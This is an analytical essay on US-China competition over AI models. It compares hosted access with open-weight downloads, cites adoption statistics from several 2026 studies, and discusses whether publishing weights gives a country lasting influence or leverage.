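Chinese forces have less need of American weights now. According to Stanford HAI, many Chinese developers began by building on Llama and its architecture, but with R1, a little over two years after ChatGPT, DeepSeek showed that China could produce a leading model of its own. Washington now also worries about its own military using Chinese models. Sharma reports that in December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

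### Visits, downloads and derived models

People often confuse hosted access with downloaded weights when they make claims about China's share of the AI market. A company can read users' questions, charge for answers or close accounts only if it hosts the model.

*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND study (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), estimated monthly website visits from 135 countries to 7 American and 13 Chinese AI services. In the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Chinese services' share rose from 3 per cent to 13 per cent. By August it had fallen back to about 6 per cent, while the American services had 93 per cent. The Chinese share was highest in developing countries and in countries with close ties to Beijing.

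These figures leave out phone apps, programming interfaces and every copy that runs on a user's own machine. Wang and Siler-Evans acknowledge that this probably understates Chinese use, since most leading Chinese models, unlike most leading American ones, are open.

The best evidence on weight files comes from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. They also became the usual starting point for new fine-tuned models.

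| Measure | Kind of use | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, August 2025 | Hosted | 6% | 93% |
| Tokens from open-weight models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | Hosted | 73% | at most 27% |
| Total downloads to March 2026 | Files | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| New derived models, February 2026 | Files | 70% | about 26% |
| Bases of national models, January 2026 | Files | 14% | nearly two-thirds |

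OpenRouter, in the second row, is a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Its figures cover only open-weight models. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* notes that its customers are mostly independent developers and start-ups watching their costs. Large companies may choose differently.

Download counts are also a poor measure of use. Automated tests can download the same small model thousands of times, while a bank that serves a million customers from one copy adds only one download. Lambert and Brand argue that the overall trend holds despite these problems because other measures show it too, and the number of derived models does support their argument.

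About three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Among large models, two American ones, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super, did far better than is usual for their size. China's lead in downloads is therefore mainly a lead in models that fit on a single chip, and it is weak evidence of how many people run a large model like Kimi K3.

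Scientific papers show a similar pattern and give better evidence of real use. Dunivin (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) searched 21 million articles and trained classifiers to separate the models researchers used from those they only mentioned. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44 per cent used an open-weight one. Qwen accounted for 22 per cent and Llama for 8.6 per cent. Kimi was the sole choice in 19 of 16,125 papers.

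Much of Qwen's popularity is domestic, and Chinese open weights have a foothold abroad but are far from dominant there. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of papers with a Chinese affiliation used Chinese open weights, compared with 9.2 per cent of those with no visible link to China.

Some established companies are building on the larger models. Fortune (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters moved document-review work from Claude to a model derived from Qwen, and that the legal technology company Harvey trained its newest model on top of Kimi K3. Harvey says the new model beats Fable 5.

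### Influence against leverage

A country that publishes popular weights can gain influence over what other people do. Engineers learn its tools, companies write software around its formats, and some users go on to buy its other products. But publishing gives the country very little leverage, meaning the power to make someone worse off if they refuse a demand, because anyone can keep the file forever.

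Sharma argues that a country that gives away weights gains leverage later, from the cloud services, training and chips that go with them. Huawei's cheap, state-financed telecom equipment spread through developing countries until they could hardly do without it, and she says China is repeating that strategy, starting with free weights. Alibaba uses Qwen to bring customers to its cloud, and Huawei trains engineers in Africa and Pakistan. DeepSeek has adopted a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day of release. She writes that customers really depend on the next release, which they don't yet have.

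The comparison with Huawei is weaker on cost, because switching models costs far less than replacing network equipment. Removing Chinese equipment from rural American networks has an approved cost of nearly 5 billion dollars and is still unfinished. Repeating AI Singapore's added training on a different base would take tens of thousands of dollars in computing, plus a good deal of testing. AI Singapore has built versions of SEA-LION on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Sharma herself calls today's dependence shallow, and regards a country that can retrain on an American model next quarter as still choosing among suppliers.

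Leads in open weights also don't seem to last. European models, almost all from the French company Mistral, were the base for 58 per cent of new derived models in January 2024 and 4 per cent two years later. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and later fell to 11 per cent. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-weight tokens fell from 37 per cent to zero within a year. These losses suggest that popularity gave neither France nor Meta much power to keep users.

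Chinese developers learned from Llama, built on it and then replaced it. Sharing the model gave the United States no leverage over them and helped create competitors to Meta.

Hosted access gave Washington real leverage in its order of June 2026. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that such control may increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence over the longer term. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI memo from a workshop held five days after the order, similarly argues that a country may be able to use a source of leverage only once before others find alternatives. It also expects governments to keep wanting access to frontier models for a few demanding tasks, even where open weights are good enough for the rest. American leverage will therefore shrink to those tasks before it disappears.

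### Why Beijing may publish less while praising openness

When Xi Jinping praised open source in July 2026, he also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI secure. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier, because Beijing cannot control who uses a powerful model after its release. That summer, the commerce ministry and developers discussed options that included a ban on public release.

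While China's models were behind, publishing them won users and goodwill, embarrassed a rival that restricted its technology, and gave away little that others could not get elsewhere. A frontier model is more valuable to keep private. If it were published, foreign hackers could turn it on Chinese networks, American companies such as Harvey could build on it, and its developer would lose some of what it could earn by selling hosted access. Having watched Washington switch off Fable 5, the Chinese government may also see some use in being able to switch off its own models.

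Beijing could keep promoting openness while Chinese companies withheld only their largest models. Most downloads are of small models, so if the companies kept publishing those, China would lose hardly any of its lead in the usual statistics. The draft export catalogue of October 2026 would let officials block the largest models, because they could stop automatically granting the licence it requires for publishing restricted models.

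### How to find out whether sharing pays

Meta's retreat from open release tests how hard it is for users to leave a base model. Llama is still the most common foundation for national models, so the governments that built on it will soon have to stay with an ageing file, pay for a hosted service or switch to another base. If most of them move to Gemma or Qwen within a year or so at little cost, publishing weights brings influence only for as long as the releases continue. If they stay because their tools and staff depend on Llama, the influence is more durable than past shifts suggest. Alibaba would provide a second test if it stopped publishing the best versions of Qwen.

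Testing Sharma's argument about the surrounding products requires different evidence. Researchers could compare countries that built on Qwen with similar countries that built on Llama, and see whether the first group later bought more Chinese chips and cloud services or sided with China more often in standards bodies. They would have to account for countries that were already close to Beijing when they chose a model. They would also need figures for how much work people do with weights on their own machines, which website visits and download counts don't measure.
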